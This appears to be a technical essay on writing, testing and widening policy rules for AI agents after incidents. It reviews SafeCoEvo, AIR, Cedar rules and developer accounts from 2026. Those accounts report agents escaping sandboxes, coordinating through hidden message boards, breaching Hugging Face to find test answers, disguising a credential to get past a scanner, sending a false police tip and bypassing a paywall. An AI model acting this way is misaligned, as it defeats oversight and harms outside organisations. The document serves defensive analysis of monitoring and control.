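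Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, wrote explicit criteria for a similar choice. After each task, a separate "evolution agent" reads a record of what the working agent did, along with a verdict on whether the result was safe and the task complete. It can then edit five kinds of text for use in later tasks. Its instructions tell it to prefer them in this order, after first considering whether to change nothing:

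1. **Memory** holds short lessons from verified failures that could apply to other tasks.
2. **Permission** holds lessons about what the user has authorised, for failures in which the agent went beyond it.
3. **Skills** are procedures for tasks with several steps. The evolution agent may add a new one only after the same failure has appeared in at least three separate tasks.
4. **The prompt** is for broad problems in how the agent makes decisions.
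5. **Guard policy** explains how to interpret the guard, a model that judges actions as safe or unsafe. One wrong verdict from the guard isn't enough reason to change it.

Each edit must come with a root cause, the failures it should prevent, the legitimate tasks it might disrupt and a test for whether it worked. This information is useful for a human team too. Under the criteria, the customer export would probably produce a permission lesson that the recipient of sensitive data must come from the user's request, not from a message the agent has read.

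In one of the paper's examples, a user reports power cuts in "the northern sector" of a city, but the agent's data lists only Sectors 1, 2 and 3. The agent notes that it can't be sure which sector the user means, but still sends a maintenance team and tries to restore power in Sector 1. A final check shows no team on its way, yet the agent reports that it has sent one. The evolution agent adds two memories, one against changing critical infrastructure while the target is uncertain and one against making claims that contradict the latest check. It doesn't change the other texts.

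Even the permission lessons are only advice to the working agent. The instructions forbid changes to guard policy that would create automatic blocking, so none of these edits is a rule of the kind used in Cedar or Sapien. An automatic check confirms that each edit has the right structure, but doesn't test it by replaying old tasks before it takes effect.

The team tested the system on 1,024 tasks in a fixed order, drawn from two benchmarks of agent safety and security. With the initial texts and guard left unchanged, 28.4% of tasks ended in an unsafe outcome and the agent completed 43.8%. Updating the texts after each task cut unsafe outcomes to 18.0% and raised completion to 75.2%. When the team also retrained the guard halfway through, the figures were 14.0% and 76.1%.

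The gains were uneven on 300 new tasks with updates switched off. On the 200 tasks involving attacks, the updated texts reduced unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero and raised completion from 2% to 86.5%. On the other 100, which tested more general safety, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23% and completion fell from 73% to 67%. That difference may be due to chance, but there is no evidence that lessons from past failures helped with new problems of this kind. A guard retrained on all 1,024 tasks brought the unsafe rate back to 17%.

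The experiment also supplied a benchmark verdict after every task, often with the evaluator's reasoning. Companies rarely get such feedback. If nobody had read the report on outgoing attachments, the customer export would have looked like a completed task.

### The first rule

Suppose a few support tasks do need the export, so the company keeps the tool. The narrowest useful rule repeats the facts of the incident:

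```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"EmailTool___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
when {
  context.input.to == "<outside-address>" &&
  context.input.attachment == "exports/customers.csv"
};
```

The rule blocks this file from going to this address, whatever the body of the email contains. It will rarely stop legitimate work, so the company can enforce it at once and lift the total block on email. If the partner asks again and the agent repeats its mistake, the engine denies the call. The rule does not block the file if it is renamed or sent to a different address.

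The condition doesn't mention the cause that the investigation found, because the partner's message is not among the engine's inputs.

A more general draft would cover any file in the export folder and any outside address:

```
when {
  context.input.attachment like "exports/*" &&
  !(context.input.to like "*@<company-domain>")
};
```

The company also has to decide how far to widen the rule. A wider condition can match legitimate emails, so the draft rule needs testing before it blocks anything.

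### Replay and trial without enforcement

To replay the draft, the company runs its logged calls through the engine with the old rule set, then again with the draft added, and lists every call whose decision changes. If the draft is a forbid rule, these are the allowed calls it would have blocked.

The incident must be on the list. If it isn't, the draft fails to catch the case it was written for, perhaps because the tool receives the full path of the file while the rule matches only a short one. A person then has to review the other calls on the list. Suppose the draft changes the decision on ten of a month's 12,000 emails: the incident, seven emails sending files to the company's auditor, and two that nobody can explain. The draft needs an exception for the auditor, and the company may have two more incidents to investigate.

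An empty list of mistakes doesn't prove that a rule never blocks legitimate calls. If it wrongly blocks a share p of them, the chance of seeing no mistake in n independent legitimate calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n for large n. For all 12,000 emails, the limit is 0.025%. But the rule is likely to disrupt legitimate emails with an export attached, and if only 20 of the emails were of this kind, the limit for them is about 14%. A month of traffic may also miss a file that the company sends once a year.

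Replay requires the same inputs as the original decision. If a rule checks whether the recipient is a partner, the engine needs the recipient's status on the day of the email, not today's. If a rule queries a language model, the answer may vary, so the company has to run the replay several times. A log also can't show what the agent would have done after a denial. It might have asked a person for help, or pasted the customer records into the body of the email.

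The next test runs the draft on live traffic without enforcing it, as in AWS's log-only mode. This can reveal problems absent from the old log, such as a new tool that saves its exports in another folder. The company should first check whether the setting applies to one rule or to the whole engine, because applying it to the whole engine also stops the existing rules from blocking. The draft gives no protection during the trial, so the narrow rule has to stay in force.

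The company can see how the agent reacts to a denial only by enforcing the rule. It can start with a small share of sessions and watch for agents that get stuck on the new rule, as one did in Reddy and colleagues' airline tests.

Once the wider rule applies everywhere, the narrow one may be redundant. The company can replay recent calls without the narrow rule and remove it if no decision changes, provided that the wider rule has no exception that would let the same incident happen again. Each remaining rule should have an owner, a link to its incident and a review date, because without them a workaround meant to last two weeks can easily become permanent.

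### AIR: letting the agent write the rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system, Agent Incident Response, that automates most of this path while the agent works. The system detects an incident, has the agent limit and repair the damage, and then generates a rule to prevent a repeat. It puts the new rule into force without replay or trial.

An AIR rule has three fields. The trigger names the tool whose use activates the rule. The check describes, in ordinary language, what counts as an incident. The remediate field tells the agent how to respond. For the customer export, a developer might write:

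```
rule @customer_export_sent
trigger send_email
check
  a file of customer records has gone to an outside address
remediate
  delete the export file,
  then report the recipient to the privacy team
end
```

After each step, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool the agent just used. The agent then judges whether the check is true, based on the current state of its environment, its latest observation and part of the recent history. If it is, the agent abandons the original task and follows the remediation instructions.

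AIR then collects the agent's plan, the tool call, the state of the environment and the check that detected the incident. From this material, the agent writes a guardrail rule for future tasks. For the export, it might produce:

```
rule @customer_export_sent_precheck
trigger send_email
check
  plan suggests emailing a customer export outside the company
block
end
```

The new rule applies after the agent has made a plan and before it calls a tool. If the agent judges that the plan matches the check, AIR blocks the action.

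Because of this division of labour, AIR can learn only from incidents that some existing rule describes. If no developer had thought of customer files leaving by email, AIR would not have detected the incident, so it could not have produced a guardrail rule from it. AIR also takes the material for the new rule from the latest step, so it may leave out an earlier cause, such as the partner's message.

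Xiao and colleagues call generating this rule "eradication", a term from traditional incident response. Nelson and colleagues use the word for removing whatever let the incident happen or persist, for example by deleting malware or fixing an exploited vulnerability. A guardrail rule blocks the agent's next attempt but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

### How well AIR prevented a repeat

The team tested AIR with three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. The code agent wrote and ran programs, the embodied agent carried out household tasks in a simulator, and the computer-use agent worked in a web browser. Developers wrote one set of AIR rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk. GPT-5 wrote a second set from a description of the agent, three sample rules and examples of risky tasks, and nobody corrected those rules. The percentages below are shares of all tasks in which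 an incident occurred.

| Agent | Author of the AIR rules | Incidents | Detected | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | developers | 567 | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Code | model | 557 | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Embodied | developers | 143 | 100% | 96.5% |
| Embodied | model | 149 | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| Computer-use | developers | 47 | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Computer-use | model | 44 | 88.6% | 79.5% |

For model-written rules, the paper reports prevention rates of 90.2% for the embodied agent and 89.7% for the computer-use agent. These rates exclude incidents that AIR failed to detect, but the 91.0% rate for the code agent includes them. When the rates are calculated on the same basis, the gap between developer-written and model-written rules is about 3 percentage points for the code agent and 10 to 12 for the other agents.

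For the code agent, AIR with model-written rules detected 471 incidents but prevented 507 from recurring, even though it generates a guardrail rule only after detecting an incident. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Rules from similar tasks may have covered the extra cases, or the agent may have acted differently the second time. The same thing happened with developer-written rules for one type of programming bug, where AIR detected 19 of 30 incidents but prevented 25 from recurring. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low detection figure to the agent often not producing the bug, but by their own definition the 30 cases include only tasks in which an incident occurred.

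In 18 of the code agent's 25 risk categories, such as deleting or publishing sensitive files, nothing could undo the harm. Nothing could undo the customer export either. Where repair was possible, it succeeded in all 122 code incidents, 134 of 143 embodied incidents and 43 of the 44 detected computer-use incidents under developer-written rules. In a separate comparison, removing the instructions in the remediate field lowered the agent's repair success rate from 92.3% to 81.0% in the household tasks and from 97.7% to 76.6% in the browser. Model-written instructions sometimes included impossible steps, such as restoring a deleted file.

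The team tested for false positives with 50 safe household tasks that closely resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. AIR flagged none as an incident. It also flagged none of 35 safe browser tasks, though the agent completed only 8 of those. By the calculation used for replay, zero out of 50 is compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 6%, and zero out of 35 with 8%. The team didn't run this test for the code agent, and the paper doesn't report how often the generated guardrail rules blocked legitimate plans, which is the figure a company would most want before enforcing them.

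Because a language model performs every check, AIR is much slower than an engine that compares arguments. Safe household tasks took 39.6 seconds on average instead of 27.4, and safe browser tasks 90.6 instead of 64.8. After an incident, writing the new rule took 36 to 94 seconds, depending on the agent. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a quick exact test first, so that the model checks code only when it contains something risky, such as a command to delete files. A smaller model could also do the checks in parallel.

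In AIR, the agent that made the mistake also judges whether it was a mistake, carries out the repair, writes the guardrail rule and later decides whether its own plan breaks that rule. A prompt injection that misleads the agent about its task may also mislead it when it checks its plan. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and propose sending cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence. That wouldn't help when an attacker has made the agent confident. A company could have the agent draft the rule and then translate it into exact conditions for an outside engine, wherever the engine has the information needed to check them.

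An experiment in the paper's appendix tests recurrence more directly. The team sampled 100 tasks each for the code and embodied agents and 50 for the computer-use agent, then ran them in three rounds. The first round began without guardrail rules. After each incident, AIR could add a rule or refine an existing one, and it kept the rules for the next round.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
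|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Embodied | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer-use | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules were enough for the code agent's 54 incidents, so most rules must have covered more than the incident that led to them. But the code agent's tests came from RedCode, where tasks within a category are very similar, and each round used the same sample of tasks. The experiment therefore shows that AIR can stop close repeats, but provides little evidence about how it would handle unfamiliar incidents. People also judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked, and the paper does not report how often assessors agreed.

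Two comparisons would make the fall in incidents easier to interpret. Running all three rounds without guardrail rules would show how much the numbers vary by chance, although chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 54 to 6. Including legitimate tasks in every round would show how many of them the rules block, which matters because a rule that blocked every program the code agent tried to run would also have cut its incidents to zero.

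## What developers changed after the incidents of 2025 and 2026

AIR wrote a new rule about a minute after recognising an incident. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, people often took days, weeks or months to notice that an agent had crossed a boundary. The two companies seldom responded by changing the kind of rule that a policy engine runs.

Both companies develop language models and run them internally as agents, to test them and to do their own work. Many of the agents were taking security tests with their usual safeguards reduced so that the companies could measure what the models could do. A customer-support agent works under more restraints, and its tasks don't include breaking into systems.

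Developers made five kinds of changes. They added narrow rules to block the routes that agents had taken, and they changed some defaults from allow to deny, for example for network connections. They added monitors that watch an agent's behaviour and can interrupt it. They isolated agents more firmly from systems that agents should never reach. Finally, they withdrew things that agents could previously use, such as a tool or the internet, or took the model itself out of service.

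### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI uses the ExploitGym evaluation to test how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents work in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. They still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal package server, running Artifactory, that supplied packages from outside. The sandbox's isolation therefore depended on the server fetching nothing except packages.

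In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the misuse of this server back to the spring. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not reach. It tried to break into the server to get them, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing protein database. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. The agents had a shared credential that let them write to the server, so they could leave notes without exploiting a security flaw. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and a month later they used another to gain administrator access to the server.

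Around 26 May one OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. While restoring it the next day, responders found that agents had taken it over.

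OpenAI rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the parts of the server with the known flaw and restricted the types of request agents could send. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, and security tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which worked differently from the old one.

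OpenAI's account gives no sign that the blocked routes had reopened. The repair closed those routes, but the agents still had a server that could reach the internet.

The leaders responsible for incident response treated the problem as a compromised server because they did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. They also did not know that agents were passing discoveries to one another. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when agents had both a message board and internet access, so the model may have learned to look for them, which no rule on the server could change.

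### Removing the way out

The agents were trying to cheat on their test and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers. They collected login credentials that its users had left exposed online and used them together with flaws in its systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

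Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 55 days after agents had first reached the internet through the package server. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the connection, but it concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which the company says contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face.

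This time OpenAI removed much of what the agents had been using:

- It blocked ExploitGym from running at all.
- It denied all outbound network access to research workloads at first, and required each workload to run inside a small virtual machine.
- It cut the agents off from the package server, then removed the server from the research environment.
- By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

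Responders also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Withdrawing models depends on a complete inventory of their saved versions. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another saved version from the same model family that it had left out of the first shutdown.

The longer-term design is close to default deny. Outbound traffic may go only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and high-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system. Two independent layers of network controls enforce this. OpenAI reasoned that blocking direct access had not been enough, because agents could reach shared services that had their own connections. The network check therefore did not meet Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked.

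OpenAI also now expects the people on call to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. In June, a run continued because nobody had concluded that it must stop. The new procedure addresses that decision more directly than any network rule, but it works only if staff follow it, even in the middle of the night.

The alerts will come partly from a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning and their tool calls. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the breach, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in an unfamiliar incident. OpenAI also reports that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's system prompt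 and surrounding software. Such attacks would then be much rarer in its products, but still possible.

Outsiders have confirmed some of this account. Hugging Face's own post-mortem supports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for test answers, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure and later updates that the security company CrowdStrike advised it and helped validate its findings. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which covers the break-in but not the warnings in May and June, the failed repair, the discovery or the later changes.

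### Watching a whole session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case of this kind of persistence, in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could submit. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the technique and used it in their own record attempts.

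In another session, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it, and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that the weakness was in checking actions one at a time, rather than in the scanner's failure to recognise this particular disguise. Each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

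OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the entire session as it develops. If the agent seems to be working around a restriction, the monitor can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether it may continue. The company also turned the incidents into tests for future models and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It then restored limited access.

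Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI gives no numbers. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, an agent connected to its owner's other machines without good reason and tried to connect to colleagues' machines. In another, an agent issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. The timeout was luck and should not make the monitor's miss count as minor. A rule that checks commands before they run would have to treat this one as dangerous.

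OpenAI says that limited and monitored use allowed it to identify the original incidents, but it does not say how soon it noticed them. It also does not say how often the monitor interrupts legitimate work, although it calls the first version deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The user decides whether to continue, and usually wants the task finished.

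OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. By then the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company knew of no serious circumvention in that time. The ExploitGym agents ran without comparable oversight because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding. Part of the company was still relying on blocks alone, although another part had learned that persistent agents look for ways around them.

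### A connection that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest had happened in April, at least 12 weeks earlier. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

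The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, the internet was available, and no agent had to escape the environment to reach it.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Over four runs, Claude took credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The registry's security systems then removed it. In a third exercise, an unreleased model compromised a company's application and stopped after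 concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and thought a clearer prompt would probably have prevented some of the behaviour. Its later assessment, in September, cast doubt on that. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. This suggests that correcting the false statement would not have been enough. The experiment changed the evidence about the setting, so it doesn't settle whether an explicit ban on outside targets would have worked.

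Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its outside partners' security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the sandbox or unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier acts at the same point as a policy engine, but a model makes the judgement instead of a set of rules.

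Anthropic wanted a similar classifier for training, but blocking an agent then might teach the model to avoid detection, because training rewards whatever succeeds. The company modified the classifier to reduce that incentive but did not explain how.

Anthropic now expects outside partners to run security tests by default without internet access, apart from a single connection to the model, and to verify this before every evaluation. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. A monitor configured with the permitted scope should end any run that leaves it.

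Cutting off internet access cannot be the remedy for tests that need it. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given access. Anthropic says it will work with testers in such cases to check whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its scope.

Anthropic also had a better safeguard elsewhere in the company. A security programme that began in April had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, but the programme overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search later brought the number of incidents to four, all in environments built by the same partner. A reliable check of that partner's connections might have prevented all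 four. Anthropic says it plans an independent review by METR. Until outsiders publish their findings, the evidence for why the incidents happened and what effect the changes had comes mainly from Anthropic itself.

### Tests on live websites

In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers less serious incidents outside security testing. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several incidents in which written limits failed in different ways.

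Claude Haiku 4.5 was producing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, under instructions that forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. In a different test, the instructions told Haiku to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. To prevent attacks, Anthropic had also limited the length of the web addresses that some tools would fetch, but several models found a way to comply with the limit while defeating its purpose.

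Anthropic discovered the police tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. The police department confirmed the submission and said that it had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

A rule against submitting forms would have prevented the tip, but it would not have stopped another model from exploiting a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation, or from using access tokens to obtain data that a local government charges for. These actions have little in common except a connection to live websites. Anthropic cut off access to live websites in all its internal evaluations, extending a restriction that had covered only security tests and some other high-risk evaluations. It also abandoned some public evaluations and moved others offline. These changes make it harder to compare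 models, because developers commonly do so using web-search benchmarks that run on the live internet.

Anthropic is restricting internet access in its internal AI evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring reliably catches Claude bypassing safeguards. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company tested its new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped them all. This test covers only known incidents.

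Anthropic removed internet access in evaluations but kept it for everyday work, where its staff still need agents that can use the web. One of the incidents happened during such work. An employee was using Claude for a statistics project when it obtained data from a US state without paying the required fee. On 25 October Anthropic confirmed that the data were vote counts from Georgia and said that Claude had not touched the voter registration system (The Business Times, *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall*, 2026). State officials also confirmed that Claude had bypassed the payment (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation*). Anthropic says it has since blocked "these kinds of actions", but does not describe the mechanism.

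### When developers removed access

The clearest examples of narrow rules in these cases are OpenAI's repairs to the package server. At that point the company thought the server was compromised, could identify the flaw, and wanted it back in service. It removed the server only after agents had found a second way through it and attacked another company. Anthropic cut off web access when its incidents had so many immediate causes that a separate rule for each would have left obvious gaps.

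The disruption that removal would cause probably mattered too. A company can postpone an evaluation without disappointing a customer. When employees needed the agent for their work, both companies relied on monitoring and blocking, although OpenAI first withdrew its long-running model temporarily. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

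Most removals were temporary or partial. Anthropic resumed its security tests with the new safeguards, and OpenAI decides separately for each workload whether a model may return. The removals gave the companies time to build a monitor or a stronger sandbox. OpenAI permanently removed the package server, which it could replace with something safer.

Both companies also tried to address the reasons agents looked for another route. OpenAI names impossible tasks in ExploitGym as one cause of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each security challenge is solvable, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for another route.

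Anthropic also tested whether training contributes to the problem. It trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic deliberately chose bad environments, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour but does not measure how much it contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings.

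These cases come from two developers, which chose what to publish and wrote most of the accounts. Developers probably respond with a narrow rule more often than these cases suggest, since a company that fixes a minor incident with one line in a rule set has little reason to write a report.

| Case | Boundary that failed | Time to discovery | Change | Kind | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
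| OpenAI, long-running model | Sandbox and credential scanner | Not stated | Paused access, then restored it with monitoring of whole sessions | Temporary withdrawal, monitor | GitHub submission was public |
| OpenAI, package server | Server's limits on what agents could fetch | One team noticed around the first internet access on 26 May; repair followed 40 days later | Removed a shared credential, blocked known flaws, restricted requests | Narrow rules | None for the repair |
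| OpenAI, Hugging Face | The rebuilt server, through a new flaw | 9 days from the start of the break-in | Removed the server and the model, restricted outbound traffic, expanded monitoring | Withdrawal, isolation, changed default, monitor | Hugging Face's post-mortem; METR and Redwood for 7–13 July |
| Anthropic, partner's security tests | Network connection that should have been closed | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | No internet by default, stronger sandboxes, classifier that blocks calls | Changed default, isolation, monitor | METR review planned |
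| Anthropic, live websites in evaluations | Prompt instructions and tool limits | 72 days for the police tip | Cut live internet from all internal evaluations | Withdrawal, monitor | Police confirmed the tip |
| Anthropic, Georgia data | State's payment barrier | Not stated | Blocked similar actions by an undisclosed method | Block, details undisclosed | State officials confirmed the bypass |

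## How wide a new rule should be

Cutting agents off from the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, is about the widest rule a company can write. The narrowest rule blocks only an exact repeat of the incident. A rule that is too narrow lets through slightly different versions of the incident, while one that is too wide blocks legitimate work.

Language models can write rules that are too narrow or too broad. When GPT-5 wrote rules for AIR's household agent, Xiao and colleagues found that some copied one example and others barely described any behaviour. A check for "put metal fork in microwave" misses every other dangerous object. A check for "microwave may cause a fire hazard" doesn't identify a particular action, so it is likely to flag ordinary cooking too. A better check would name the property that makes the fork dangerous, such as "a metal object goes into the microwave". This would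 catch spoons and foil without flagging potatoes, but it would still miss a sealed jar, which is dangerous for a different reason.

In AIR's tests, one rule could usually cover a group of tasks where the agent misbehaved in similar ways, but a different kind of risk needed a new rule. The model-written sets had 25 rules for 750 coding tasks, 20 for 250 household tasks and 25 for 210 browser tasks. The coding tasks were so alike that these ratios reflect the benchmarks at least as much as the rules.

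### Rules and standards

Lawmakers have the same problem. They can forbid driving faster than 50 km/h in a town, or they can require drivers to go at a safe speed. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterward.

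Because of this timing, a rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, since someone has to decide in advance what it should cover. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to interpret it before they act and a court has to interpret it again afterwards. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires of them.

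For the company whose support agent emailed out its customer table, a rule might be "no file from the export folder may go to an outside address". A standard might be "do not share customer data in a way that could harm a customer". A policy engine can test the rule directly, but the standard needs an interpreter, which can be a language model or an employee who approves the email. Unlike a court, the interpreter has to decide before the email goes out, because the company can't recall it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that people struggle to consistently interpret rules written in ordinary language, and that AI agents may struggle more.

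How wide a rule should be depends heavily on how often the situation comes up. Suppose staff need 16 hours to write and test an exact condition, and two minutes to review one email. The exact rule saves time after 480 emails. If the agent sends 3,000 outside emails a month, it reaches that number in about five days. But in the company's log, only ten emails a month went outside with an export attached, and at that rate reaching 480 would take four years. Reviewing those ten emails would take 20 minutes a month. The company could therefore block known routes with exact rules and hold the rare, serious cases for a person, as long as the reviewer gets few enough to read each one properly.

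Width is a separate matter from the choice between a rule and a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats a command's level of detail and the time at which it gets that detail as two different characteristics. All four combinations are possible for the support agent:

| | Content fixed in advance | Content decided when the call arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | No exports to outside addresses | No sharing that could harm a customer |
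| Detailed | Exports only to listed recipients, each for listed data | Weigh the recipient, the purpose, the sensitivity of the data and the customer's wishes |

If the simple rule on exports blocks the company's auditor, the company can add detail to the rule instead of replacing it with a standard, as long as the engine has the information to test that detail.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) proposes a way to decide which requirements belong in a policy engine. It recommends runtime guardrails where events are observable, rules are crisp and someone has to intervene before harm occurs. A rule about sending a file meets all three conditions, but a rule against actions that "could harm a customer" isn't crisp. The paper assigns other requirements to the system's architecture, human review or later checks. It illustrates the method with a case study and leaves tests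 on real deployments to future work.

### Eight calls and four rules

A small set of test calls makes the trade-off easier to see. Four of these would harm the company's customers and four are ordinary work:

| Call | Harmful or legitimate |
|---|---|
| The same export goes to the same outside address | Harmful |
| The same export goes to another outside address | Harmful |
| Customer records go out in the body of an outside email | Harmful |
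| The agent uploads the export to an outside file-sharing site | Harmful |
| An outside email contains no customer data | Legitimate |
| An export goes to an approved auditor | Legitimate |
| A customer's own record goes to that customer | Legitimate |
| An export goes to a colleague inside the company | Legitimate |

The company considers four rules:

| Rule | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
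|---|---|---|
| Block email to the address in the incident | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Block emailed exports to all outsiders | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Block all outside email | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Block customer data, by any route, unless the recipient is approved for it | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Each wider email rule blocks another harmful call, but also more legitimate ones. Even a ban on all outside email misses the upload, because that call uses a different tool. With an exception for the auditor, the second rule would block two harmful calls and no legitimate ones in this test, which is better than the first rule. Adding detail can therefore improve a rule without widening it.

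The last rule does best because it uses different information. In the notation of FORGE, the monitor that tracks where data came from, it could read:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a, r), DataAbout(a, c), !Approved(r, c).
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The rule denies an action `a` that sends content to an outside recipient `r` if that content depends on data about customer `c` and `r` is not approved to receive that data. Each customer is approved to receive their own record, and the auditor is approved to receive every customer's.

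The perfect score holds only if the monitor tracks every route and the list of approvals is right. If the upload tool isn't connected to the monitor, the fourth harmful call gets through. If the monitor marks everything the agent writes after looking up a record, as FORGE does, the rule may also block the email that contains no customer data. The list has to record which data each recipient may have. Suppose the partner whose request led to the incident has a contract to receive a few campaign contacts. If the list only marks the partner as approved, the rule allows the whole customer table to go to the same address again.

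Counting calls also treats all eight as equally common and equally important. Suppose a wider rule would block some additional calls, and a share q of them are harmful. Let H be the average cost of letting a harmful call through and L the average cost of blocking a legitimate one. The wider rule is worth having if

qH > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L / (H + L)

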